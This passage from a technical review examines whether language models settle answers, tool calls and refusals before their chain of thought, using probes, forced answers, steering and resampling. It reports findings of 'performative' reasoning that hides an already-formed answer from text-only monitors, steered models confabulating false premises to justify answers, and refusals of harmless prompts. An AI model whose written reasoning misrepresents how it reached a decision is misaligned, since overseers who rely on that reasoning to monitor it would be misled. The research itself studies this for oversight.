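Cox and colleagues also checked how much the final answers depended on the written reasoning. For each of the 20 combinations of model and task, they took 50 responses with correct answers and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, followed by "So the best answer is:". In 18 of the 20 combinations, at most 20% of the answers changed. Both exceptions were on Sports Understanding, where Gemma 2 9B changed 52% of its answers and Qwen 2.5 1.5B changed 32%.

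Forced answers and probes can give conflicting evidence about what is available at step zero. On Logical Deduction, Qwen 2.5 3B gave the same answer in all 50 cases when its reasoning was cut, but the probe's AUC was only 0.69. The model may have worked out the answer after the cut, while processing the words "So the best answer is:", or its hidden state at the colon may have held the answer in a form that a single direction misses.

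Gemma 2 9B shows the opposite on Sports Understanding, with an AUC of 0.956 but 26 of 50 answers changed. The ellipsis itself probably caused many of these changes. The model was right on 89.0% of the questions with reasoning. If going without reasoning had made it lose 52% of those correct answers, its accuracy could not have been above 54%, but it got 77.8% when the prompt and its examples asked for only the answer.

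The researchers also had GPT-5 make small edits to the reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. Depending on the model, these edits changed 52% to 78% of the answers on Anachronisms, 18% to 40% on Logical Deduction, 16% to 54% on Sports Understanding and 10% to 38% on Social Chemistry.

The Anachronisms results show that a model can have an answer before it reasons and still change it in response to the reasoning. The answer was almost perfectly readable from the hidden states at step zero, and the models seldom changed it when the reasoning was missing. But when the reasoning text supported the opposite answer, they usually gave that answer instead.

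### Steering towards the wrong answer

To test whether the direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of w to the hidden state at every token after the prompt:

x′ = x + αw

A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". The experiment used questions the model had answered correctly, pushed the model towards the wrong answer, and raised the size of α from 0 to 20 in steps of 2. The edit applied only to the layer where the probe had worked best.

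The difference of averages is better for steering than the weights of a trained classifier. Such weights also cancel noise, as Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) note in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, and generally do not point along the difference between two groups. With the difference of averages, α = 1 would move the average "no" state at the colon exactly onto the average "yes" state. Values of 8 or 20 move it far past that point, to states the model may never produce on its own.

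As a control, the researchers steered along random directions of the same length, at right angles to w. As the edits grew, the share of answers these changed approached 50%, the rate expected if a model can no longer reason and guesses on yes-or-no questions. Steering along w changed more answers than random directions did in every combination of model and task. The difference was largest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, mainly because random directions disturbed these larger models less.

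An abstract of the same work, *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, reported that steering changed answers in over 50% of cases. Guessing alone could produce a rate near 50%, so the evidence is how much more often steering along w changes answers than steering along random directions does. The July revision says only that steering "often" changes the answer.

Very strong steering also prevented some models from answering in the required form. The researchers omitted any setting with fewer than 20 usable responses, and the flip rates at the highest strengths cover only usable responses.

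### False premises and conclusions that do not follow

When steering produced a wrong answer, the reasoning often changed to support it. In one example, a model steered towards "yes" on Sports Understanding wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which made the sentence in question seem plausible. Cox and colleagues use "confabulation" for cases like this, where a false premise leads logically to the wrong answer. They use "non-entailment" for cases where the premises are true but the conclusion does not follow. For example, Gemma 2 2B correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement "Limes is the cheapest" as implausible.

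GPT-5-mini checked the steered responses for false premises (confabulation) and conclusions that didn't follow (non-entailment). In a random sample of 200, it found only confabulation in 47, only non-entailment in 40, both in 108, and neither in five. When it classified the same responses again, it gave the same label 81.5% of the time.

Cox and colleagues argue that confabulation requires working reasoning, because the model has to choose a false premise that supports the answer it is being steered toward. This is a good argument that steering did not cause general damage to the model in those cases. But in over half the sample, the model combined false premises with a conclusion that did not follow from them. This became more common with stronger steering, as one would expect if steering was also degrading the model.

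How to interpret the false premises also depends on what the direction w represents. If w represents plausibility, adding it may make the model treat the facts as more plausible. The statement about Messi would then follow from this altered judgement, rather than from the model defending an answer it had already chosen. Both accounts can produce the same text, so the false premises are not enough to tell which is correct.

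### What the steering leaves open

The edit began after step zero and continued through the tokens where the model wrote its answer. It may therefore have pushed the model towards the word "yes" only at that point, without affecting any earlier preference. Such a push would produce non-entailment, because the reasoning would stay correct while the answer changed. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and suggest stopping the edit before the answer phrase in future experiments.

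The hidden state at the colon also stayed unchanged. The experiment shows that a direction found at step zero can change the answer when researchers add it during the reasoning. It did not test whether the amount of this direction present at step zero normally affects the answer, which would require changing only the state at step zero.

Such edits do not always work, even when a probe can read the information being edited. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studied addition in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model. At the last token of the prompt, probes could read whether each column would receive a carry, the 1 passed from the column to its right. Adding the probe's direction did not change the carries as intended. Replacing the hidden states just before the relevant step with those from a problem with the opposite carry never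 produced the answer that the new carry called for in 64 problems. A method that learned which part of the state to exchange succeeded in 12.5% of cases. The model may still use carry information somewhere these edits missed, but the successful probe gave no reliable way to control it.

### Reasoning models

Cox and colleagues tested one reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, with the same methods. The probe's AUC was above 0.9 on Anachronisms, but on the remaining tasks it was considerably lower than in the other models. Steering changed hardly more answers than random directions did, even on Anachronisms, where the probe could predict the answer. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models settle most answers during the chain of thought, because reinforcement learning has made that text matter more to the outcome. Since they tested only one such model, steering could also have failed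 because of the choice of layer or the steering method. Steering can change other choices in reasoning models. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used it to reverse between 7% and 79% of decisions about calling a tool, depending on the model and benchmark.

Probes have also found an early preference in a larger reasoning model, though its strength varied by task. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained probes on Qwen3-32B and tested them from the first tokens of its reasoning. On CommonsenseQA and MMLU, the probes could partly predict the final answer almost immediately. On tasks that require many dependent steps, such as deciding whether a digit occurs an even number of times in a list, their early predictions were close to chance. On almost all of the 12 tasks, the probe's early answer was correct less often than the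 model's own answer with thinking switched off.

These early readings seldom favoured one answer strongly. Xu and colleagues found that, within the first five tokens, the normalised entropy of the probe's predictions fell below 0.1 on 16.2% of CommonsenseQA questions, 12.4% of MMLU questions, 1.2% of GPQA questions and none of the digit-counting questions. This entropy measures the probe's uncertainty, which may differ from the model's. Still, although a probe can detect an early preference on average in a model trained to reason, that preference was rarely clear enough on a single question to replace the reasoning.

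### The next candidate or the final answer

While a model reasons, it often names answers that it later rejects. Just before it writes one of these answers, its hidden state must contain the information needed to produce it. A probe trained to find the final answer might therefore be detecting the next answer the model will write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, designed a test to distinguish between a signal for the final answer and one for the next answer in the text.

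They took the hidden state one token before the model first named a wrong candidate, and before it had named the right one. They trained two probes of the same design on these hidden states, one to predict the candidate about to appear and the other to predict the final answer. A probe that could detect only upcoming words would succeed at the first prediction and fail at the second.

Their main task, DecisionDepth, consists of synthetic puzzles in which every candidate appears once in the same role, so surface features don't reveal the answer. The models wrote their reasoning as ordinary text with thinking mode off, and the analysis included only runs that ended in the correct answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe predicted the next candidate with 0.966 accuracy and the final answer with 0.221 accuracy.

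Guessing succeeds at different rates for the two targets. With K candidates, a guess at the final answer is right 1/K of the time. The next mention is always a wrong candidate here, so a probe that had learned merely to avoid the right one would succeed 1/(K − 1) of the time. Averaged over the 353 puzzles, these rates were 0.186 and 0.234. Han and colleagues subtract them before comparing the targets:

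(0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) ≈ 0.70

The corresponding gap for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.575. For Qwen3.5-4B on Logical Deduction puzzles with five or seven objects, accuracy was 0.705 for the next mention and 0.166 for the final answer. These puzzles are related to those Cox and colleagues used, but harder. Some of the positions in the Qwen3.5-4B test came after the model had named the right answer, which makes that result harder to interpret.

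The timing fits the same explanation. Sixteen tokens before Qwen3.5-4B first wrote its answer in the conclusion, the probe identified that answer with an accuracy of 0.182, no better than guessing. Accuracy rose to 0.393 at four tokens before and 0.857 at one token before, then fell to 0.389 two tokens after. A researcher who looked only at the highest value could wrongly conclude that the model chose its answer when it was about to write it.

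A weak result for the final answer might mean only that the probe was too insensitive. To test this, Han and colleagues added a known signal for the right answer to the hidden states. The probe's accuracy rose from 0.221 without the signal to 0.317 at a tenth of full strength and 0.975 at full strength, so it could detect a fairly faint signal of this kind. The check would not reveal an answer that the model might represent in another form.

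They also swapped hidden states within a single run, replacing the state just before one candidate's name with the state from just before another's. The next name changed to match the new state in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the new state came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases. The experiment was exploratory, and a state from just before a name would almost certainly help produce that name. Still, the low rate of changed answers shows that researchers can control what a model mentions next with little visible effect on its conclusion.

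### When the final answer is easier to read

Han and colleagues found the opposite pattern when Qwen3-8B answered MMLU questions with thinking mode on. This time their probe pooled hidden states from all the text so far, and they tested it at every position in the reasoning where the next option to appear differed from the model's final choice. At one layer, the probe's accuracy exceeded that of always predicting the most common letter by 0.230 for the next option and by 0.628 for the final answer.

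The probe could predict the model's final answer before the model had referred to any option by letter, with an advantage of 0.402 over always guessing the most common letter. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's choice 79.8% of the time and the correct option 11.5% of the time. Cox and colleagues found a similar pattern on Anachronisms, in a model that does reason at length.

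The comparison between the two targets is slightly uneven because the final answer stays the same throughout a run, while the next option keeps changing. A probe that pools a long stretch of text has many chances to detect a target that stays constant. Han and colleagues found that the two targets ranked in the same order after adjusting for how much each score could improve, but they do not treat the difference as a measure of how much information the model contains.

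They could not establish why the pattern reversed, because the model, task, positions and probe had all changed. They tried to vary these separately, but the probes for the next candidate did not train properly on DecisionDepth. In an exploratory run on MMLU, Qwen3.5-4B showed roughly the same preference for the final answer as Qwen3-8B at the more reliable of the two layers. Qwen3.5-4B had given 0.966 and 0.221 on DecisionDepth, so the choice of model is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

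### How far the objection reaches at step zero

At step zero, the model is usually about to write the opening of its reasoning, not a candidate answer. The success of a probe at the colon after "Let's think step by step" therefore cannot be explained by an answer about to appear in the next token. This form of the objection does not apply to the AUCs that Cox and colleagues report, or to most of the early readings by Xu and colleagues.

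A milder version of this concern still applies. The worked examples in Cox and colleagues' prompts followed a fixed pattern, so the first sentence of the reasoning may differ between questions that end in "yes" and those that end in "no". On Anachronisms, a model about to point out that iPhones did not exist in 1945 is also about to answer "yes". A probe could detect the coming remark and predict the answer from it. Training a second probe to predict the content of the first sentence would help to show whether the original probe detects the answer itself or only the coming remark.

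The objection applies more directly to the steering. Cox and colleagues changed the hidden states right up to the answer, including at the tokens where "yes" or "no" was about to appear. At those tokens, a direction can affect the next word without affecting a decision. Han and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the steering results, because their own attempt at steering failed a preliminary check.

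Forcing a model to answer always measures a word it is about to produce, so this method cannot show whether the model had settled on that answer before it was asked for one.

Han and colleagues also tested a probe at step zero, the end of the prompt, and it predicted the final answer no better than guessing. Its accuracy on DecisionDepth was 0.178, when guessing would give 0.180. The largest probe they tried, a network with 6.3 million parameters, reached 0.959 on the puzzles it had trained on, but no probe of any size exceeded 0.193 on new puzzles. Control tasks are meant to expose this kind of memorisation.

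The DecisionDepth result is easy to reconcile with the high AUCs on Anachronisms. Qwen3.5-4B needs several steps to solve the DecisionDepth puzzles and gets 98.7% of them right with written reasoning, so there may be no answer to find before it starts reasoning. The MMLU result is more surprising, because the probe's accuracy at the end of the prompt was 0.266 (guessing would give 0.250), even though the probe could recover an artificial signal at a tenth of full strength with an accuracy of 0.882.

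Differences in method could explain why Xu and colleagues found an early signal on MMLU and Han and colleagues did not. Han and colleagues read a single late layer, where the model is preparing its next word, while Xu and colleagues got their best results between the middle and the last layers. Their models also differed greatly in size. The probe for MMLU had to identify the position of the chosen option, from A to D, and a model may encode which content is right before it links that content to a letter. In the yes-or-no tasks of Cox and colleagues, a probe can succeed by detecting one general concept, such as plausibility, that means the same thing in every question.

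In a small experiment, Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. Driving is correct because the car has to be there, but the model chose walking in 95% of the answers that made a recommendation. Jo gave its hidden states to a second model trained to answer questions about them. In five of six runs that ended correctly with "drive", the second model still reported "walk" at the last token before the recommendation.

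If this is right, the early preference for walking persisted until the model wrote something else. Six runs of one question are too few to establish that, and the method was sensitive to how Jo worded the question to the second model. At positions where the answer "walk" was already in the text, the second model found it in 11 of 16 runs when Jo asked whether the model would say walk or drive, but in only two of 16 when Jo asked what answer it would give.

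## Choices to use a tool or refuse a request

A language model often has to choose an action as well as an answer. It may call a tool (an outside program such as a calculator or a weather service) or reply without one, and it may comply with a request or refuse it. Researchers have looked for early preferences in both kinds of choice, using models trained to reason at length. Most of the models in the steering experiments on yes-or-no answers were not trained this way.

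### Calling a tool

Esakkiraja and colleagues tested two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) and When2Call, a benchmark about whether to call a tool. They trained logistic probes to predict whether the model would call a tool. A logistic probe turns a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state into a probability. At step zero, the probes' AUC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three.

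The probes became less accurate about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then recovered. The early prediction matched the one at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time. Some of this agreement could be due to chance, since two unrelated probes that each predict a tool call for 70% of requests would agree on 58% of them. GPT-OSS-20B showed the same early dip, but its early and late predictions agreed less often.

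Esakkiraja and colleagues steered with a direction taken from the hidden states before the reasoning, which reversed 7% to 79% of decisions. Steering with an unrelated direction reversed none. The table shows the runs in which they compared the reasoning with and without steering. Each figure is based on 100 requests.

| Model and benchmark | Calls prevented | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 45% | 62% |
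| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The last row used a steering strength of 30 and the others used 12, so the figures for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL may be high only because the steering was stronger. In all eight groups, the model's unsteered reasoning was longer, on average, for decisions that flipped under steering than for those that didn't. When the researchers induced tool calls in Qwen3-4B on When2Call, for example, the unsteered reasoning averaged 420 tokens for decisions that flipped and 158 for those that didn't. Steering may therefore work best on choices that the model already found difficult.

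In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the available tool could only set the volume. The model made no call without steering, but when steered, it noted that the tool didn't play music, speculated about what the user might want, and concluded that the correct action was to set the volume to 100.

Two other language models sorted the steered responses into six categories. They agreed on 58 of the 62 cases in which steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool on When2Call. In 53 of these, both judged that the reasoning had invented facts, settings or user wishes to justify the call. Steering away from a call more often produced long, hesitant reasoning. In one example, a model would almost certainly have searched for a hair salon in Pleasanton without steering. With steering, its reasoning raised doubts about whether it also needed the name of the state, and it wrote nearly three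 times as much and asked the user for more information.

These justifications look like post-hoc reasoning. But as with the steered yes-or-no answers, the steering may have distorted the model's judgement of whether one of the tools fits the request, and the reasoning may have followed from that judgement.

### Predicting refusals

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) studied refusals in Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. It used 2,500 harmful prompts and 6,750 harmless ones, many of which resembled harmful requests. Four classifiers judged whether each final response was a refusal.

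A probe on the first token of the reasoning predicted refusal with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95, scored separately for harmful and harmless prompts. The probe was applied one token after step zero, but the token's text alone was a poor predictor of refusal. Probes on the prompt were weak over most of its length and improved sharply near the end, which suggests the signal was largely present before the reasoning began.

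Ri and colleagues then cut off each chain of thought at several points and sampled eight final responses from each point. They measured disagreement as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals. This is 0 when all eight responses agree and 1 when they split evenly. After 20% of the reasoning, the average was below 0.2, whereas it would be 0.875 if a fair coin decided each response.

Disagreement is measured separately at each cut, so it can miss a change in outcome between cuts. If all eight responses were refusals after 20% of the reasoning and all eight complied after 60%, disagreement would be zero both times. To detect such changes, a second test sampled 100 responses before and after each point where the reasoning shifted in stance, for example from willingness to help to concern about harm. These shifts in stance occurred in 15% to 34% of chains, depending on the model, and 71% to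 92% of the shifts had no statistically significant effect on the share of refusals.

Ri and colleagues sampled 32 responses per prompt with thinking on and 32 with it off, and the majority outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts. Where it changed, thinking tended to make three of the models comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, and GPT-OSS-20B refuse more of both, so the models did not become better at telling the two apart.

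### Resampling the chain of thought

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested the influence of the chain of thought more directly. They generated five chains for each of 2,446 prompts and five responses from each chain, then scored every response from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. If the prompt alone determined the outcome, all responses to a prompt would score the same, whichever chain they followed.

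The table gives the average standard deviation of the scores, first over all responses to a prompt and then over responses that shared a chain.

| Model | Same prompt | Same prompt and chain |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Part of this fall would appear even if the chains had no influence, because small groups tend to have lower standard deviations. Suppose 24 of the 25 responses to a prompt are refusals and one complies by chance. The standard deviation is 0.196 over all 25 but averages only 0.08 within the groups of five. This 59% fall is larger than the fall in any of the first three models, so their averages are weak evidence that the chains had an influence. The fall of more than 90% in GPT-OSS-20B is too large to explain this way.

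Individual prompts give clearer evidence. One user asked for a social media post arguing that surrogacy should be prohibited. GPT-OSS-20B gave ten responses from each of five chains. It complied in all ten for two of the chains and refused in all ten for the other three. The prompt was the same each time, so the hidden states at step zero were too, and the difference must have come from the text of the chains. Yamaguchi and colleagues found prompts with this pattern in all four models.

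In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence often determined the outcome on such prompts. For a request about identity theft, the average score was 0.98 when the chain opened with the model "trying to figure out" how someone might do it, and 0.00 when it opened with the model noting that someone was asking. The same openings had similar effects on the Qwen model distilled from the same teacher. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became fixed more gradually during the reasoning.

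### How both findings can hold

The two studies measure different things, because an AUC compares different prompts while resampling compares several runs of one prompt. A probe at step zero gives every run of a prompt the same score, but it can still have a very high AUC if runs of the same prompt rarely differ in outcome.

Suppose a model always refuses 40 of 100 prompts and always complies with another 40. It refuses the remaining 20 half the time, depending entirely on which chain of thought it happens to write. A probe that scored each prompt by its refusal rate would have an AUC of 0.98 on one run of each prompt, even though the chain of thought determines the outcome on a fifth of them.

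Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B appear in both studies, and their refusals are consistent with this. A prompt with an even split between refusal and full compliance would have a standard deviation of 0.5. The average standard deviations of 0.105 and 0.045 are far lower, so most prompts must have produced similar outcomes on every run.

The timing is also compatible, because Ri and colleagues made their first cut after the model had written a fifth of its reasoning, including the opening sentence that mattered so much in the distilled model. The early text can therefore settle an outcome that was open before the reasoning began, and the rest of the reasoning then changes little.

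A refusal that a probe can predict before reasoning starts may still depend partly on the reasoning the model then writes. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond a Single Direction* that hidden states and written reasoning together sustained refusal in a distilled DeepSeek model.

### A decision or a feature of the request

A probe that predicts an action may be detecting a feature of the request instead of a decision, just as the probe for anachronisms may have detected implausibility. For example, if a user asks to hear a song and the only tool sets the volume, any competent model will probably represent the mismatch. Models usually make no call when no tool fits, so a probe that detected only the mismatch would predict their behaviour well. Similarly, a probe that detected only a harmful topic could predict refusals.

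*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (NeurIPS 2025) shows that language models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. Steering along a harmfulness direction could make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful. Steering along a refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgement of harm. A probe trained to predict refusals could use either signal, or both.

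Ri and colleagues partly addressed this by scoring harmful and harmless prompts separately, so a probe could not succeed just by telling the two groups apart. But each group combined several datasets with very different refusal rates. Among the harmless prompts, GPT-OSS-20B refused 58.1% of those from OR-Bench, 42.9% from FalseReject and 3.0% from CoCoNot. At these rates, a probe that recognised only which of the three datasets a prompt came from would have an AUC of about 0.67, well below the reported values but well above chance. The study's text control used the first word of the reasoning, not the words of the prompt, so it doesn't test whether the probe was recognising the dataset.

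Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, used stricter controls to study another choice of action, in which Qwen3-8B read part of a group conversation and decided whether to speak or stay silent. They compared their probe with a simple classifier that saw only the words of the conversation. They also tested the probe within particular kinds of situation, such as a factual mistake or an undefined term, so that it couldn't succeed by recognising the kind of situation.

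Before the reasoning, the AUC was 0.664 for the probe and 0.631 for the text classifier, a difference within the margin of error. After the reasoning, the probe's AUC was 0.976, but it could have been detecting a conclusion the model had already written. When the model was fine-tuned to decide without reasoning, the probe's AUC was 0.997 at the end of the prompt, so the method could detect an early decision when there was one.

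The kind of situation was easier to read early. A probe choosing among five kinds was right about 51% of the time before the reasoning, compared with 29% for probes trained on shuffled labels. By the end of the reasoning, its accuracy had fallen to 34%. If the model had always spoken in some kinds of situation and stayed silent in others, this probe would have seemed to predict the model's decision. However, Mendi and Bent found a modest early signal beyond the text when they used full conversations instead of short reconstructed ones, so their result does not rule out early decisions in general.

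For tools, the equivalent control is to measure whether the model needs a tool separately from whether it calls one. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) describes a probe that predicts this need from the last token of the prompt. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, probed for both the need and the call. They counted a tool as necessary if the model failed at least once in ten attempts without it. By this standard, Qwen3-8B often chose badly on 4,000 arithmetic problems, calling a calculator on 1,526 that it could reliably solve alone and not calling one on 140 that it couldn't.

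With so many mismatches, the correlation between Qwen3-8B needing the calculator and calling it was only 0.22. The probes for the call exceeded 0.4 on the same scale at many positions, so they must have detected something besides need. Cheng and colleagues also found that the directions for need and for calling were almost at right angles in the late layers at the last token of the prompt. But the first token after the prompt determined whether a call began, so the model had no long reasoning in which to reconsider. The probes could also have used some other feature of the problem, such as the size of the numbers.

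A better test would use requests where the feature doesn't match the model's choice. For tools, these could be requests where a suitable tool exists but the model doesn't call it. For refusals, they could be equally harmful prompts from one dataset, only some of which the model refuses. Comparing two models on the same prompts would also help. Both would get the same request and the same available tools, so if they choose differently, a probe that predicts each model's own choice must be using information beyond the request.

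Even if a probe passed such tests, the model might not use the information the probe reads. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) reports an intervention on 200 pairs of prompts. In each pair, the first prompt led the model to call a tool and the second led it to write an analysis. Researchers copied the value of a single internal feature from the first prompt to the second, at the point where the model was about to choose between these actions. The model then called a tool in 37.0% of cases, compared with 6.5% when they copied a control feature instead. The edit came at the moment of choice, so the experiment does not test a preference formed before a long chain of thought.

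## Following the answer through the chain of thought

An early preference could vanish as soon as a model starts reasoning, or it could last to the end and become the final answer. A single measurement before the reasoning starts can't distinguish these cases, so several groups of researchers have measured the model's preferred answer repeatedly, from the start of the reasoning to the end. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* (March 2026) did this for two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B.

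### Three readings of the same chain

The Goodfire researchers used GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU. Both offer four options per question. MMLU questions mostly test recall, while GPQA questions usually require several steps of reasoning. The models reasoned as usual, and the researchers then used three methods to read the answer at many points along each chain.

The researchers cut off the model's reasoning partway and made it answer. They also trained a probe to predict the model's final answer from its hidden states up to that point. In a third test, they gave the text so far to another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, and asked which option the first model seemed to be settling on. They told Gemini not to solve the question itself, and to reply "N/A" if the text showed no clear leaning.

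On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers accurately predicted the final answer from the start of the reasoning. Gemini, which saw only the text, reached similar accuracy later. The researchers call reasoning "performative" when the model already has a confident answer that its text doesn't yet show. On GPQA, all three methods were much less accurate at the start and improved more gradually.

The researchers measured the gap by fitting a smooth curve to each method's accuracy, comparing the curves' slopes in each twentieth of the chain, and averaging the differences.

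| Model and benchmark | Probe against text monitor | Forced answer against text monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 0.85 to 0.95 over a chain, while the monitor's rises from 0.45 to 0.95. The slopes are 0.10 and 0.50, so the gap is 0.40. If the probe instead rises from 0.50 to 0.90 and the monitor from 0.30 to 0.70, the gap is 0, even though the probe is 20 points ahead throughout. A gap near 0 therefore means the two accuracies rose at the same pace, which doesn't rule out an early preference in the model.

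R1 does seem to have had an early preference on some GPQA questions. At the start of its reasoning, at least one of the probe and the forced answer matched the final answer on about 60% of questions. Two random guesses, each right a quarter of the time, would include the final answer on at most 50%. The contrast between the benchmarks is also much weaker for GPT-OSS, whose gap on GPQA is about half its gap on MMLU.

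Part of the gap may come from how models write. Many discuss every option before choosing one, and Gemini was instructed to treat such a review as neutral. A model that leans towards B but discusses A, C and D first will look performative by this measure, whether or not the discussion could have changed its answer.

### Why single-token probes failed

The probe predicted R1's final answers on MMLU with 87.98% accuracy, averaged over all positions in the chains of thought. A linear probe given the hidden state at only one token reached 31.85%, barely above the roughly 28% expected by chance.

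Cox and colleagues succeeded with a single-token probe, but it always read the same position and only had to distinguish "yes" from "no". The Goodfire probe had to identify one of four letters at any point in a long chain of thought. Most tokens in the chain belong to intermediate remarks, and the hidden state at such a token may contain little information about the final answer beyond what the model needs for its next few words.

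The successful probe was an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token and combines the tokens' hidden states using those weights. If the model's preference is clear at only a few tokens, the probe can give those tokens most of the weight. The researchers trained it on chains cut at random points so that it would work on chains of any length.

To check that the probe wasn't computing the answers itself, the researchers trained an identical one on random labels, and its accuracy was 28.24%. This control is weak, because a probe trained on random labels would fail to predict real answers however powerful it was. The forced answers are better evidence, since they require no training and show the same contrast between MMLU and GPQA.

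### Confident chains and changes of mind

In 215 of R1's 522 MMLU chains (41%), the probe's confidence in the final answer started at 90% or higher and never fell below 90%. One of these chains answered a question about what "New World Order" meant. The probe's confidence in option B was above 90% as soon as the prompt ended, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

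On a question about the output of a line of Python code, R1 initially favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2. The probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90% as the reasoning went through the options. In the 38th paragraph, the reasoning turned to how Python 3 differs, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed. A rule that stopped the reasoning at 90% confidence would have left the wrong answer in place.

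Gemini also marked the paragraphs in which a model backtracked, reported a sudden insight or reconsidered an earlier step. R1 did so 2.0 times per 100 paragraphs in the 215 steadily confident chains and 4.5 times in the others. The corresponding rates for GPT-OSS were 5.3 and 9.6.

Steadily confident chains still had around half as many of these turns per paragraph as the other chains, so the summary of *Reasoning Theater* goes too far in saying that the turns occur "almost exclusively" in chains where the probe's prediction shifts a lot. The turns also didn't reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's prediction. In R1's chains on MMLU, turns were about twice as likely in the ten paragraphs after a shift of 20 percentage points as at other times, but this wasn't the case on GPQA. A phrase like "wait, let me reconsider" is so far only weak evidence that the model's preference is changing.

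### Larger models start further ahead

The Goodfire researchers repeated the MMLU experiment on four distilled DeepSeek models. The best probe's accuracy, averaged over the whole chain, was 55% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 64% for 7 billion, 72% for 14 billion, 73% for 32 billion and 88% for R1, which has 671 billion. In the smallest model, the probe started near chance and improved mainly in the second half of the reasoning.

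The probe's lead over the text monitor was also smaller in the smaller models. This fits the contrast between MMLU and GPQA, because a small model may need to reason through a question that a large model can answer from memory. However, the models differed in training as well as size. R1 learned to reason through reinforcement learning, while the smaller models were trained on text that R1 generated. The probes for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models also worked well at some layers and failed at others, so there may have been problems in training the probes.

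In these two models, forced answers became less accurate over the second half of the reasoning, while the probe improved. The researchers suggest that a model interrupted mid-calculation may give an answer that fits the current step instead of the one it favours overall. A change in the forced answer therefore does not always mean that the model's preference has changed.

### How often the answer changes

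Datta and colleagues forced an answer after every sentence of the chain of thought and counted how often it changed. In their main result, Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, changed its answer on only 32% of questions and wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change.

Forced answers often flicker, changing for a sentence or two and then changing back. The researchers therefore also counted changes in a smoothed series, in which a new answer counts only once it has lasted for several sentences. On mathematics problems, this reduced the average number of changes per chain from 7.15 to 1.64. The smoothed results for Qwen3-4B vary greatly by task:

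| Task | Answer changed at least once | Average tokens after the last change |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 33.0% | 867 |
| Mathematics problems with numerical answers | 76.5% | 1,193 |
| Writing a search query | 37.0% | 107 |
| Choosing a tool | 1.2% | 856 |

The overall figure of 32% depends on this mix of tasks. Tool choices made up 1,000 of the 3,500 examples, and without them the share would be about 43%.

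The average of 760 tokens also needs care. It is close to the unweighted mean of the four values in the last column, and those values seem to cover only chains in which the answer changed. If they covered every chain, almost all the reasoning about tools would count as coming after the last change, but Datta and colleagues put the share at 57%. If only chains with a change are included, the value for tools comes from about a dozen chains but counts for a quarter of the average.

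The contrast between multiple-choice and mathematics questions also held in the other models tested, larger Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS-20B. After smoothing, answers changed on 27% to 41% of the multiple-choice questions and 62% to 87% of the mathematics problems. The answer format explains some of this difference, because a model with no early preference still has a one-in-four chance of starting with the letter it will end up choosing, but is very unlikely to start with the number it will end up giving.

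An answer that never changes can easily be wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of extremely difficult academic questions, the answer stayed the same throughout the reasoning on 49% of questions, but overall accuracy was 5.2%. Even if every correct answer was one that never changed, at least 89% of the unchanged answers were wrong.

Reasoning can also help on a task where most answers never change. When Qwen3-4B had to answer without reasoning, its accuracy fell by 15 percentage points on the multiple-choice questions and 60 on the mathematics problems. Two-thirds of its multiple-choice answers had stayed the same throughout its reasoning, so the benefit there came from changes to the remaining third.

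### What the reasoning text adds

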